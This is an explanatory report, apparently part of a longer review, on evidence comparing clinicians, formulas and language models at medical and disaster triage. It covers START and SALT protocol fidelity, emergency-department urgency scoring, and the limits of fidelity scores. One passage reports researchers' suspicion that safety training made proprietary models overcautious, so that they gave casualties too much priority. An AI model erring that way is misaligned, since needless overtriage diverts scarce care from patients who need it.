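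*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, roughly equal in 65 and less accurate in 8, and clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

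A formula gives each fact the same weight every time, while a clinician may weigh the same fact differently when tired or influenced by the memory of the last patient. But clinicians are good at gathering the facts, and in some of these studies the formula's inputs were clinicians' own impressions. Noora Health divides the work similarly between its language model and its rules.

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The broken leg is easy to verify and practically settles the question, but it is too rare for the formula to include. Meehl worried that people who are allowed to make such exceptions would make too many. The one consistent feature of the eight studies in Grove's data that favored clinicians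 was that the clinicians had more information than the formula used. But extra information didn't reliably help, since formulas outperformed clinicians by more when the clinicians had also interviewed the person.

By Meehl's standard, a closed bridge is a better reason to override a triage formula than a hoarse voice. A dispatcher can confirm that the bridge is shut, and no ambulance can cross it. Hoarseness after a fire makes an airway injury more likely but not certain, and it is common enough for designers to write a rule about it.

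None of this shows that START works well. Statisticians usually fit formulas like the ones Meehl studied to the outcomes of earlier cases, while START's designers needed checks that a crew could do in seconds. Later researchers found that formulas with roughly chosen weights also predict well, but those formulas still add up all the facts, whereas START stops at the first check that yields a colour.

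### Clinicians against medical scores

Formulas have less of an advantage in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reviewed 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and clinicians' judgment. The rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 of them. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in both it raised more false alarms.

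Triage nurses also compare well with scores based on vital signs. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) used 361,927 adult visits to a hospital in Rome to compare nurses' triage categories with five early warning scores as predictors of death or intensive care within 24 hours. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the nurses' categories rated 0.872 and the best warning score 0.875, a difference that could easily be chance. The other four warning scores did worse.

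The nurses' top category included about 60 percent of the patients who died or went to intensive care. The best warning score would have raised about 21,500 false alarms with its cut-off set to catch the same share, while the nurses raised 12,500.

However, the regional triage system tells these nurses to interpret vital signs in the light of the whole patient, so they were not departing from a protocol. The result therefore supports protocols that leave room for judgment. The nurse's category may itself have influenced the outcome, because a doctor who sees a patient sooner may send that patient to intensive care sooner. The researchers also excluded trauma patients, who make up most of the casualties in a bombing or a train crash.

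### Ambulance crews

US guidelines on which injured patients should go to a trauma centre include the crew's own judgment as a criterion, so a worried paramedic can choose a trauma centre for a patient who meets no other criterion. A study of 213,869 injured patients whom 47 ambulance agencies in the western United States took to hospital between 2006 and 2008 found that 41,191 met at least one criterion. Crews cited their own judgment for 40 percent of that group, more than any other criterion. It was the only criterion met by 21 percent, or about 8,800 people.

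After the researchers accounted for the other criteria, the odds of a serious injury were 23 percent higher when the crew had cited judgment, with a confidence interval from 3 to 47 percent. The crew's judgment therefore adds a little information to the checklist, though the amount varied between sites.

That criterion can only add patients. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2024) also captured decisions to leave patients out. It covered four ambulance services whose crews use checklists to identify patients for a major trauma centre. For 2,757 patients, the researchers compared what the crew did with the result the checklist would have given for the recorded observations. They counted a crew's decision as positive if the crew took the patient to a major trauma centre and called ahead. Their reference standard was an expert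 definition of who would benefit from rapid care at such a centre.

| Ambulance service | Checklist: sensitivity | Checklist: specificity | Crews: sensitivity | Crews: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 56% | 85% | 68% | 89% |
| West Midlands | 46% | 88% | 48% | 98% |
| Yorkshire | 52% | 84% | 51% | 94% |
| South Western | 33% | 92% | 26% | 98% |

Crews in London found more of the seriously injured than their checklist would have and raised fewer false alarms. Crews in the West Midlands and Yorkshire found about as many as their checklists would have, with far fewer false alarms. About 31 in every 1,000 injured patients had major trauma. At the West Midlands rates, the checklist would find 14 of those 31 and send about 120 other people to the trauma centre, while the crews would find 15 and send about 20 others. South Western crews also raised fewer false alarms, but they missed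 more seriously injured patients than their checklist would have.

Fuller and colleagues scored each checklist on all 2,757 patients but each service's crews only on their own patients, so the scores aren't fully comparable. The table also leaves out the checklists' optional steps that ask crews to use discretion. Nobody recorded whether a crew had consulted the checklist and overruled it or had never looked at it.

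The crews' decisions also depended heavily on age. They identified 81 percent of seriously injured children under 16 but only 23 percent of seriously injured people over 90. Fuller and colleagues suggest that crews were selecting the patients who would benefit most from specialist care. Crews may also have missed serious injuries in old people who had fallen at home. Fewer than 1 percent of the patients whom crews left out later had an urgent trauma intervention. This is reassuring, although a smaller hospital may not have offered every intervention a patient needed.

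Fuller and colleagues conclude that pressing crews to follow the checklist more closely could make triage worse. That seems right where the aim is to avoid false alarms, but it would be harder to defend in a service whose crews already miss three quarters of the seriously injured.

Some departures also have little to do with the patient's condition. *The role of emergency medical service providers in the decision-making process*, a Dutch study, reports that crews followed the criteria for the highest-level trauma centre for 72 percent of adults in one region and 42 percent in another, where distance to the centre influenced where they went. A long drive can be a good reason to choose a nearer hospital, but that choice doesn't show how well the crew judged the injury.

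### Telephone triage

Nurses who answer medical calls often work with software that recommends how soon the caller should be seen. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage*, the plan for a trial in general practice, cites a Swedish study in which nurses often overrode such recommendations. It is much less clear whether this benefits callers. *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021) notes large gaps in research on the overall quality of these services.

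*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It followed 15,196 calls in a Midwestern health system in which a nurse asked an emergency physician to review the software's advice. The physicians relied on their own judgment and seldom spoke to the caller. They agreed with the software in 56 percent of cases, chose less urgent care in 34 percent and more urgent care in 10 percent.

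Of the 5,164 callers whom physicians downgraded, 32 percent still came to an emergency department within 72 hours, and the departments sent 92 percent of those home. Hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 130, or 2.5 percent of everyone downgraded, compared with 6.8 percent of upgraded callers. This difference is weak evidence of good judgment, because more of the upgraded callers went to a department, as they had been told to. Among callers who went, the shares were much closer, at roughly 8 percent of those downgraded and 9 percent of those upgraded.

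The researchers didn't track deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, so they can't show that the downgrades were safe. Physicians may also have upgraded some patients because the clinic was about to close. If the software advised a visit within four hours, the physician had to choose between sending the patient to the emergency department and making them wait longer.

A Danish study suggests that software makes triage more cautious. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls. General practitioners had undertriaged 7.3 percent of their callers, compared with 3.7 percent for nurses using decision software. The nurses overtriaged 9.1 percent of their callers, a higher rate than the general practitioners. The two groups differed in profession as well as in software, so the study can't show how much of the difference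 came from the software.

### Why departures can look worse or better than they are

Clinicians depart from protocols more often in difficult cases, and patients with difficult problems tend to do worse whatever the clinician decides. Case difficulty is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome and creates a misleading link between them.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 casualties are straightforward, and 2 percent of them die whatever the crew does. The other 200 are hard cases, of whom 20 percent die if the crew follows the protocol and 15 percent die if it departs from it. The crew departs from the protocol for 160 of the hard cases and for nobody else.

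| | Casualties | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew departed | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| Crew followed the protocol | 840 | 24 | 2.9% |

Departures appear to be five times as deadly, although they saved eight lives.

Confounding can also make departures look better than they are. The physicians in Fogelson's study presumably downgraded the callers who sounded least ill, and few of those callers would have needed a hospital bed whatever advice they got. Their low admission rate is consistent with good downgrades, but also with an unnecessary review of people who were going to be fine. Researchers need randomization, or something close to it, to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for making it.

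### Blood thinners and the missing harm

Economists avoided part of this problem in a study of prescribing for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners lower that risk but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Doctors can use a score called CHADS2 to decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke.

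*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examined nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. The study used the first mention of the score in each doctor's notes to establish when that doctor knew about it. Even after that date, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

To judge these departures, the researchers estimated how much a blood thinner helps different kinds of patients. They used eight randomized trials, which avoid the bias that comes from doctors choosing whom to treat. The estimated reduction in the chance of a stroke ranged from 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the patient. Most of the doctors' departures did not follow these differences, and overall the doctors distributed the treatment about as well as random assignment would have.

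The researchers estimated that strict adherence to the existing score would prevent 18 percent more strokes for each bleed caused. Stricter adherence to a guideline they had improved with machine learning could prevent 24 percent more. Making every doctor aware of the score would prevent only 1 percent more. These estimates suggest that the main problem was that doctors knew the rule but didn't follow it.

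*Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, cast doubt on that conclusion. The trials had shown which patients gain most from blood thinners but not which are harmed most, and the paper reports that the patients with the most to gain also tend to have the highest risk of bleeding. The trials had also enrolled patients with a lower risk of bleeding. About 2.7 percent of them bled without treatment, compared with an estimated 5 percent of the veterans.

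Suppose a blood thinner would lower patient A's chance of a stroke by 8 percentage points and patient B's by 4, and that a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the drug raises each patient's chance of a bleed by 3 points, A's net gain is 5 points and B's is 1, so a doctor who treats only B has made a mistake. But if A is frail, and the drug raises A's chance of a bleed by 6 points and B's by 1, then A's net gain is 2 points and B's is 3, so the doctor was right to treat only B.

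Abaluck and colleagues modeled two scenarios for the harm from bleeding. If the harm is unrelated to the benefit of treatment, none of the doctors did better than the CHADS2 score. If it rises in proportion to a patient's underlying risk of bleeding, more than 90 percent of them did better, and following the score could be worse than treating patients at random. The trials are too small to show which scenario is closer to the truth. The doctors seemed to weigh the risk of bleeding, which the score leaves out.

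So the 24 percent figure is weak evidence that departures harm patients in prescribing, and even weaker evidence that they do in triage. A paramedic at a bombing lacks the patient records and time to think that a doctor prescribing a blood thinner has, which might make the paramedic's departures worse. But the paramedic can see and hear things that no record contains. An unneeded red tag can also delay someone else's treatment, whereas an unneeded prescription mostly harms the patient who takes it.

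The reason for the reversal does apply to triage. Researchers who judge departures by a standard that omits something clinicians care about will count good decisions as errors. The exercises that Carenzo and colleagues marked against START's own tags have this weakness.

### Nurses working with a model

The closest evidence to AI triage comes from emergency departments where nurses could accept or reject a model's suggestion. Taylor and colleagues studied more than 170,000 visits to three departments in the northeastern United States. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, describes the tool as a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. The tool suggested an ESI level with a short reason, and the nurse recorded whether they agreed before assigning a level.

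Nurses who mostly agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. A nurse who accepted every suggestion would match the AI's performance exactly, so the first group's advantage must have come from the occasions when they disagreed with it.

Suppose the AI is right about 700 of 1,000 patients. One nurse overrides it 50 times, correcting 35 errors but making 15 right answers wrong, and ends up with 720 correct. Another overrides it 400 times, correcting 150 errors but making 250 right answers wrong, and ends up with 600. The second nurse corrected more of the AI's mistakes but treated too many patients as exceptions, as Meehl feared clinicians would.

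Agreeing more often doesn't necessarily make someone a better nurse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgment to begin with, and so knew when to go along with the AI. The researchers didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, funded the study, and three of its authors list the company as an affiliation in a related paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025).

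A study at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York is less favourable to nurses. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict whether each patient would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and a machine learning model 85.4 percent. The nurses identified 65 percent of the patients who were admitted, and the model identified 71 percent. With a stricter cut-off, the model's accuracy rose to 86.7 percent. Adding the nurse's prediction as a vote did not improve on this, giving 86.2 percent.

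Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for START, because someone who always predicted "no" would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The model also used the nurse's ESI level and written triage notes, so it already included much of the nurse's judgment before the vote, and the study can't show that it would do as well without a nurse. Needing admission is also different from needing urgent care. A frail patient may need a bed but be able to wait for it, while someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home that evening.

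The nurses could answer only yes or no, so a confident prediction counted the same as a guess. This may matter a great deal, because Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt certain. Cameron's team suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they are sure, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs.

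### Which side of the comparison AI is on

AI can fall on either side of Meehl's comparison. The models at Mount Sinai and in Taylor's study are formulas in Meehl's sense, because they learned their weights from the records of earlier patients and combine the facts the same way each time. When such a model disagrees with a clinician about a typical patient, the research since 1954 gives some reason to side with the model if its training data included similar patients and an outcome that matters for triage.

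A language model reasoning freely about a case works more like Meehl's clinician. It selects and weighs the facts afresh each time, and its answer can change with how somebody describes the case. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarizes a test in which playing down a patient's symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by nearly 12. A formula given a breathing rate of 32 produces the same answer whether or not a relative insists that it's nothing serious. Running on a computer is therefore no reason to credit a language model with the formulas' record.

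But a language model can notice a broken leg even when a formula has no input for one. Meehl's work suggests using the model to gather facts for a formula, and letting it override the result only for a fact that is rare, easy to check and close to decisive. The model could then change the ambulance plan when the bridge closes, but the hoarse man's case would still need a separate rule.

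## How faithfully language models apply START and SALT

A hospital that tells a language model to follow START needs to know how well the model can do it, because a language model, unlike ordinary code, may get the rule wrong. Researchers test this by giving models written descriptions of casualties and counting how often the model's tag matches the protocol's. Most published tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the kinds of errors those models made are still worth knowing.

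### GPT-4 in 2023

An early experiment, *ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage*, gave ChatGPT the same questionnaire before and after explaining START to it. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 26.7 to 80 percent. Medical students had averaged 64.3 percent on the same questions. ChatGPT's scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably had about 15 cases.

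*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, 2024) describes a much larger test. Five disaster physicians wrote nine prompts, and a script ran each prompt through GPT-4 ten times for each of 391 written descriptions of casualties. Two specialists had already tagged the casualties by START, and a third settled the 46 cases on which they disagreed. GPT-4 matched the specialists' tags 63.9 percent of the time, overtriaged 32.9 percent and undertriaged 3.1 percent. People using START in exercises average 73 percent accuracy.

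The undertriage rate looks reassuring only because so few of the casualties belonged in red:

| Correct tag | Casualties | GPT-4 agreed | Priority too high | Priority too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 35 | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| Yellow | 130 | 50.8% | 45.0% | 4.2% |
| Green | 201 | 69.4% | 30.6% | 0.04% |
| Black | 25 | 64.6% | 35.4% | – |

GPT-4 gave too low a priority to almost one in five of the most urgent casualties, and it tagged nearly half of the yellow casualties red. With its worst prompt, it scored below the 51 percent that a program would have scored by tagging every casualty green.

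To measure consistency, the researchers borrowed a method that factories use to check measuring instruments. It divides the variation in results among its sources. Most of the variation came from real differences between casualties, as it should. Repeating the same prompt on the same casualty accounted for 14.0 percent, and changing the prompt's wording accounted for 4.1 percent. The total of 18.1 percent falls within the 10 to 30 percent range that published guidelines for the method consider adequate only for low-risk uses, which do not include disaster triage.

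GPT-4 gave the same tag all ten times for only 49 percent of the combinations of prompt and casualty. For 9 percent, its answers were at least two steps apart on the scale of red, yellow, green and black, so the same casualty might get red on one attempt and green on the next. Wording also mattered more than the 4.1 percent figure suggests, since accuracy ranged from 46.7 percent with one prompt to 72.0 percent with another. The script required GPT-4 to answer with only the colour, so it couldn't reason in writing first, which may have lowered its accuracy.

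*Repeatability, Reproducibility, and Diagnostic Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT)* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) reports slightly different results: 61.4 percent accuracy, 33.6 percent overtriage and 5.0 percent undertriage. The two papers almost certainly report the same study and should count as one piece of evidence. They share the same five authors, 391 casualties, nine prompts and 35,190 attempts, of which 35,102 produced a valid answer. A revised answer key would explain why the accuracy changed while everything else stayed the same.

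### Training cases and ethical instructions

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tested six models on 87 cases from training materials for START and its version for children. Four of the models were proprietary (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku) and two were open (Mixtral 8x22B and the much smaller Mistral 7B). All except Mistral 7B consistently did better than guessing.

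The proprietary models mostly erred by giving casualties too much priority, and the open models by giving too little. Kirch and colleagues suspect that safety training made the proprietary models overcautious. They consider neglecting a patient the more serious error, though that is less clear when beds are scarce. They rank black above green, reasoning that dying patients still receive comfort care, while Franc ranks black last, so the two studies' error rates aren't directly comparable.

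The researchers also added ethical instructions to the prompt. Telling the models to follow utilitarian principles lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Telling them to follow deontological principles, which concern duties rather than consequences, lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku. The utilitarian instruction cut GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by about 60 percent. With that reduction, a model that was right 70 percent of the time would be right about 49 percent of the time. Plain, factual wording worked best. A hospital that adds "save as many lives as possible" to its instructions to make the model more careful may therefore make it follow START less closely.

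Some of the cases leave out information needed to apply START exactly. In one, a drunk 21-year-old with a deformed arm shouts that it hurts. The training answer is green, but START gives green only to people who can walk, and the description does not mention walking. In another, a man on a stretcher has stopped breathing and has a failing pulse. The training answer is black, but START requires the responder to open his airway first, and the description does not mention anyone doing so. The models' instructions also defined the four categories without naming START or listing its checks. A model may therefore give a wrong answer on this benchmark because it hasn't learned START, or only because it filled a gap differently from the trainers.

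### Two thousand synthetic casualties

Hagiwara and colleagues avoided these gaps by generating their cases. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) wrote a short description of each casualty and a set of signs. Software kept a case only if the signs led to the intended START tag and agreed with the description. This produced 500 cases for each of the four colours. Three doctors who saw synthetic cases paired with cases from *TRIAGE* could not tell which were synthetic.

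Hagiwara and colleagues then tested six models on samples of these cases and on the 54 adult cases from *TRIAGE*, using the same instructions as *TRIAGE*. Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3 Opus, which was no longer available.

| Model | *TRIAGE* adult cases | Synthetic cases, same mix of tags | Synthetic cases, equal numbers of each tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% | 82% |
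| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% | 22% |

Accuracy also depended on the tag. Black and yellow casualties made up 26 percent of the first mix of synthetic cases and 50 percent of the second. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85 percent on the first mix to 79 percent on the second, which implies that it was roughly 25 points less accurate on black and yellow casualties than on red and green ones. Claude Opus 4 did equally well on both mixes. Some models also tended to confuse red casualties with yellow ones.

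The researchers treat the synthetic cases as a faithful substitute for the human-written ones because models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.92). But that figure depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which did badly on both sets. Without it, the correlation among the other five models is about 0.55. A correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are equally high on both sets, and Claude Opus 4 scored 26 points higher on the synthetic cases. The most likely reason is that those cases always contain the facts that START needs.

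So 92 percent is probably a fair estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 agrees with START when a casualty's description is short and complete. Agreement is not quite the same as fidelity, though. The green examples that Hagiwara and colleagues print are people walking around with scratches or scraped knees, and anyone with common sense would call those injuries minor without having heard of START. Testing whether a model will follow START against its own judgment requires casualties for whom the two would give different tags, like the hoarse man from the fire, and a generator that writes a plausible casualty to fit each tag will seldom produce one.

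### Simulated battlefield casualties

In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues at the software company Kitware tested how their language model triaged casualties with and without a protocol in its instructions. The test was part of DARPA's In the Moment programme. A physiology simulator modelled 1,000 synthetic casualties, based on the demographics and injuries of soldiers, for 15 minutes after injury. Software then tagged each casualty by START, by SALT and by the BCD Sieve, a British military protocol. The language model read a text description of the casualty at the 15-minute point and assigned a tag, with no protocol and with each of the three in turn.

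Using three protocols on the same casualties improves on the earlier designs because it helps distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that relies on its own sense of urgency. If START and SALT give a casualty different tags, a model that relies on its own sense of urgency cannot match both.

Without a protocol, the model rated casualties as less severe than any of the three protocols did, assigning too many green and yellow tags and too few red ones. Giving it a protocol improved its agreement with all three. Adding worked examples, each with a casualty, the correct tag and an explanation, improved agreement further, and the best result came from START with examples. Under SALT and the BCD Sieve, however, the examples led the model to tag more yellow casualties red. Veenhuis and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few yellow casualties. A related study, *Language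 Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), found that models were generally easier to steer toward a focus on protocol than toward other attributes, and hardest to steer toward fairness.

The unaided model was lenient, whereas GPT-4 tended to overtriage. This leniency may reflect the choice of model, since *TRIAGE* found the same leniency in open models, or how the simulator describes battlefield injuries. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model without a protocol will err toward overtriage.

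The SALT result also needs caution because SALT gives no cut-off for survival. Software can assign SALT tags only after a programmer has turned the responder's judgment into a fixed rule, so a model that disagrees with the software may be applying SALT just as faithfully as the programmer did.

### Letting code apply the rule

Nobody appears to have published a test of START or SALT on a model released in 2026. The journal's page for *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* lists 35 works that cite it. One compares ChatGPT-5 with nurses in an emergency department, but judging by their titles, none is a new test of either protocol. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, seems to be the newest named model with a published START score.

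The closest evidence on a newer model comes from telephone triage, where Janiszewski and colleagues used GPT-5.2. The unaided model was 47 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 90 percent when they pasted the relevant guideline into the prompt and let the model choose, and to 95 percent with their full system, which handed the last step to code. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model the guideline, and using code for the last step halved the remaining errors.

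The researchers think that a model processing the guideline as a whole does not follow the order of its questions, although the first "yes" is supposed to decide the case. START has the same structure. A casualty who can walk but is breathing 34 times a minute is green, because START stops at the first check. A model that processes all five checks together may well assign red because of the breathing rate. Code that runs the checks in order avoids this error, though the error might help the patient in this case.

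GPT-5.2 was also more consistent than GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the task differed from Franc's. Over ten runs on 50 cases, GPT-5.2 gave the same level of urgency every time for 80 percent of cases unaided, 88 percent with the guideline in the prompt, and 94 percent when code applied the rule. The unaided model got 12 of the 50 cases wrong on every run, so its consistency did not ensure correct answers.

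Jagga and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear gain in accuracy when code rather than the model applied Noora Health's rules. But the models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* had the ESI rules in their instructions and still gave too little weight to what patients mentioned later. Putting a protocol in the prompt helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it to all the facts.

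With START, a language model would need to extract only five findings from the paramedic's words, and code would assign the tag, so the system could go wrong only in the extraction. Suppose the model gets each finding right 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. A walking casualty is tagged green at the first check, so 98 percent of them get the correct tag. A yellow casualty needs all five findings to be right, which happens only about 90 percent of the time. An error at the first check turns the tag green, and an error at any of the last three turns it red.

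Missing facts are a bigger problem. Janiszewski and colleagues treat anything the caller's notes do not mention as absent. If a START program did the same with the wrist pulse, it would tag a casualty red whenever a paramedic forgot to mention the pulse. Their system's accuracy fell to 41 and 58 percent on two outside sets of cases, which clinical experts judged to contain too little information to settle without asking the patient more questions. In over half of its errors on the first set, the system found no answer, which is more useful than a confident guess if someone can supply the missing fact. The researchers are developing a version that can mark a finding as unknown and ask about it.

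Cameras have similar trouble supplying the facts. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based system tested in two DARPA Triage Challenge exercises with 20 casualties in all. Vision models looked for signs such as heavy bleeding and breathing trouble, and probabilistic rules written by experts combined them. Adding the rules raised triage accuracy from 14 to 53 percent and the share of needed assessments that the system could make from 31 to 95 percent. If both pairs of figures refer to the same casualties, accuracy among those it did assess rose only from about 45 to 56 percent, so the rules mainly helped the system reach an answer from incomplete evidence.

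Code can take over less of SALT than of START, because SALT's questions about minor injuries and survival call for judgment. If the language model answers them, its judgment separates green patients from yellow and red patients from grey.

### When the protocol is the answer key

In all of the START and SALT tests above, the correct answer is the protocol's tag, whether specialists, trainers or software worked it out. Every departure from the protocol is therefore scored as an error, even one that would save the patient.

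A model that recognizes the hoarse man's burned airway and does not classify him as minor has correctly applied the definition of that category in the instructions for *TRIAGE* and Hagiwara's study. It would still lose a point, because the answer key would list him as green.

A fidelity score also can't distinguish good departures from bad ones. Suppose START mis-sorts 20 of 100 casualties, and three models tag them all:

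| Model | Departures from START | Errors corrected | Correct tags made wrong | Fidelity score | Casualties mis-sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| B | 15 | 12 | 3 | 85% | 11 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 12 | 85% | 29 |

Model A gets a perfect score but mis-sorts nearly twice as many people as model B. Models B and C have the same score, although a hospital should want B and would be reckless to use C. Franc's 63.9 percent is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4 often gave the same casualty different tags, so it is unlikely that many of its departures from the protocol were wise, but the score alone could not have established that.

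Models can also be scored against patient outcomes. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) labels emergency patients by whether they went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours or died in hospital. A model scored this way would get credit for raising the priority of a walking man who later needed a breathing tube. But the paper's first results cover only 64 patients and come from statistical models rather than language models. Outcomes also cannot settle every case. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on the system that Kitware used, describes triage as a field where "there is often no single correct answer", because people disagree about whom to treat first even when they agree about the injuries.

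## How well AI judges urgency in emergency departments

Unlike the START and SALT exercises, emergency departments can provide records of what happened to patients after triage. Suppose a nurse places a patient at level 3, and the patient goes to intensive care that night. If an AI system given only the triage notes chose the more urgent level 2, it picked up urgency that the assigned level didn't reflect. Most studies of AI triage would count this as an AI error, because they measure how often the AI agrees with the clinician who assigned the level.

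### Agreement with clinicians

The largest comparison of this kind comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the triage notes of 39,375 patients and asked them to assign each patient an ESI level. The notes contained the patient's age and symptoms, and usually vital signs. The correct answer was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patient arrived.

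The best model matched the physicians for 61.7 percent of patients. DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest weighted kappa, 0.467, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 0.465. The paper's abstract reports about the same score for Claude Sonnet 4, but its results section gives 0.402. GPT-5 scored much lower, at 0.258 in its slower "Thinking" mode and 0.176 in its "Instant" mode. All seven models tended to overtriage.

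Weighted kappa is a form of kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the version used here,

*κ* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average squared distance between the two raters' levels for the same patient, and *D*ₑ is the average if the two sets of levels were paired at random. Confusing level 1 with level 3 therefore counts four times as much as confusing level 2 with level 3. A score of 0 is no better than chance.

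These scores don't show how well the models judged urgency, because the physicians' levels may have been wrong. Nurses in the large Californian study mis-sorted about 32 percent of visits. If the Greek physicians erred as often, a model that sorted every patient correctly would have matched them only about 68 percent of the time. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only the notes. Each model answered the same prompt, which asked for the ESI level, the right clinic and a prediction of admission together, and which nobody had adjusted for any of the models.

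A model can also err in opposite directions on related questions. GPT-5 in Thinking mode assigned triage levels that were too urgent on average, but it missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted. A hospital that chose it for its caution at triage might find it less cautious about whom to send home.

### Guidelines and similar cases

Wong used a more careful standard for 236 visits to one Hong Kong hospital. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience rated the urgency of each case without knowing the level assigned at the time, and a third settled their disagreements. The nurses and the model, DeepSeek-V3, had only the information known at triage.

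On its own, the model agreed with the nurses' consensus for 54.2 percent of patients. A second version first searched Hong Kong's triage guidelines and the records of 3,000 other visits to the same hospital, then added the relevant rules and similar cases to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval, raised agreement to 80.2 percent. With the five triage levels combined into three groups, overtriage fell from 28.8 to 12.7 percent, and undertriage was low in both versions, at 1.7 and 1.3 percent. Weighted kappa rose from 0.801 to 0.902, about the same as the agreement between the expert nurses, 0.887.

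The unaided model had a much higher kappa than any model in Thessaloniki, even though it was right less often. Part of the reason is probably the mix of patients. Suppose a model is one level off for 45 percent of patients and correct for the rest, so that *D*ₒ is 0.45. If most patients belong in the middle levels, *D*ₑ may be only 0.9, and kappa is 0.50. If more patients belong at the extremes, *D*ₑ may be 2.25, and kappa is 0.80 with the same errors. The Hong Kong sample deliberately included extra patients from the rare categories, so its kappa can't be compared directly with the Greek one.

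Retrieval doesn't always help this much. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to abstracts of medical research while it triaged 2,000 real cases from Boston. Exact agreement with the recorded ESI level rose only from 64.4 to 65.8 percent. The two studies used different models and patients, but the contrast suggests that the models mostly lacked knowledge of how a particular hospital uses its levels, not of medicine.

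If so, much of the gain in Hong Kong came from learning local practice. That helps keep a hospital's triage levels consistent, but the retrieved cases also include the nurses' mistakes, which the model may reproduce.

### What happened to the patients

Wong also checked the results against what later happened to 226 patients, 130 of whom met a published definition of high severity. The system with retrieval had given high priority to 124 of those 130 (95.4 percent), while the nurses who originally triaged them had done so for 117 (90.0 percent). Among the other 96 patients, the system's false-alarm rate was no higher than the nurses'.

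This is direct but limited evidence that a language model can detect urgency that the assigned category misses. The whole difference comes from seven patients at one hospital, on twelve sampled days. Some of the seven may have been in little danger, because the definition of high severity was broad enough to cover more than half of the patients. The system also worked from notes after the event, with no queue of people waiting.

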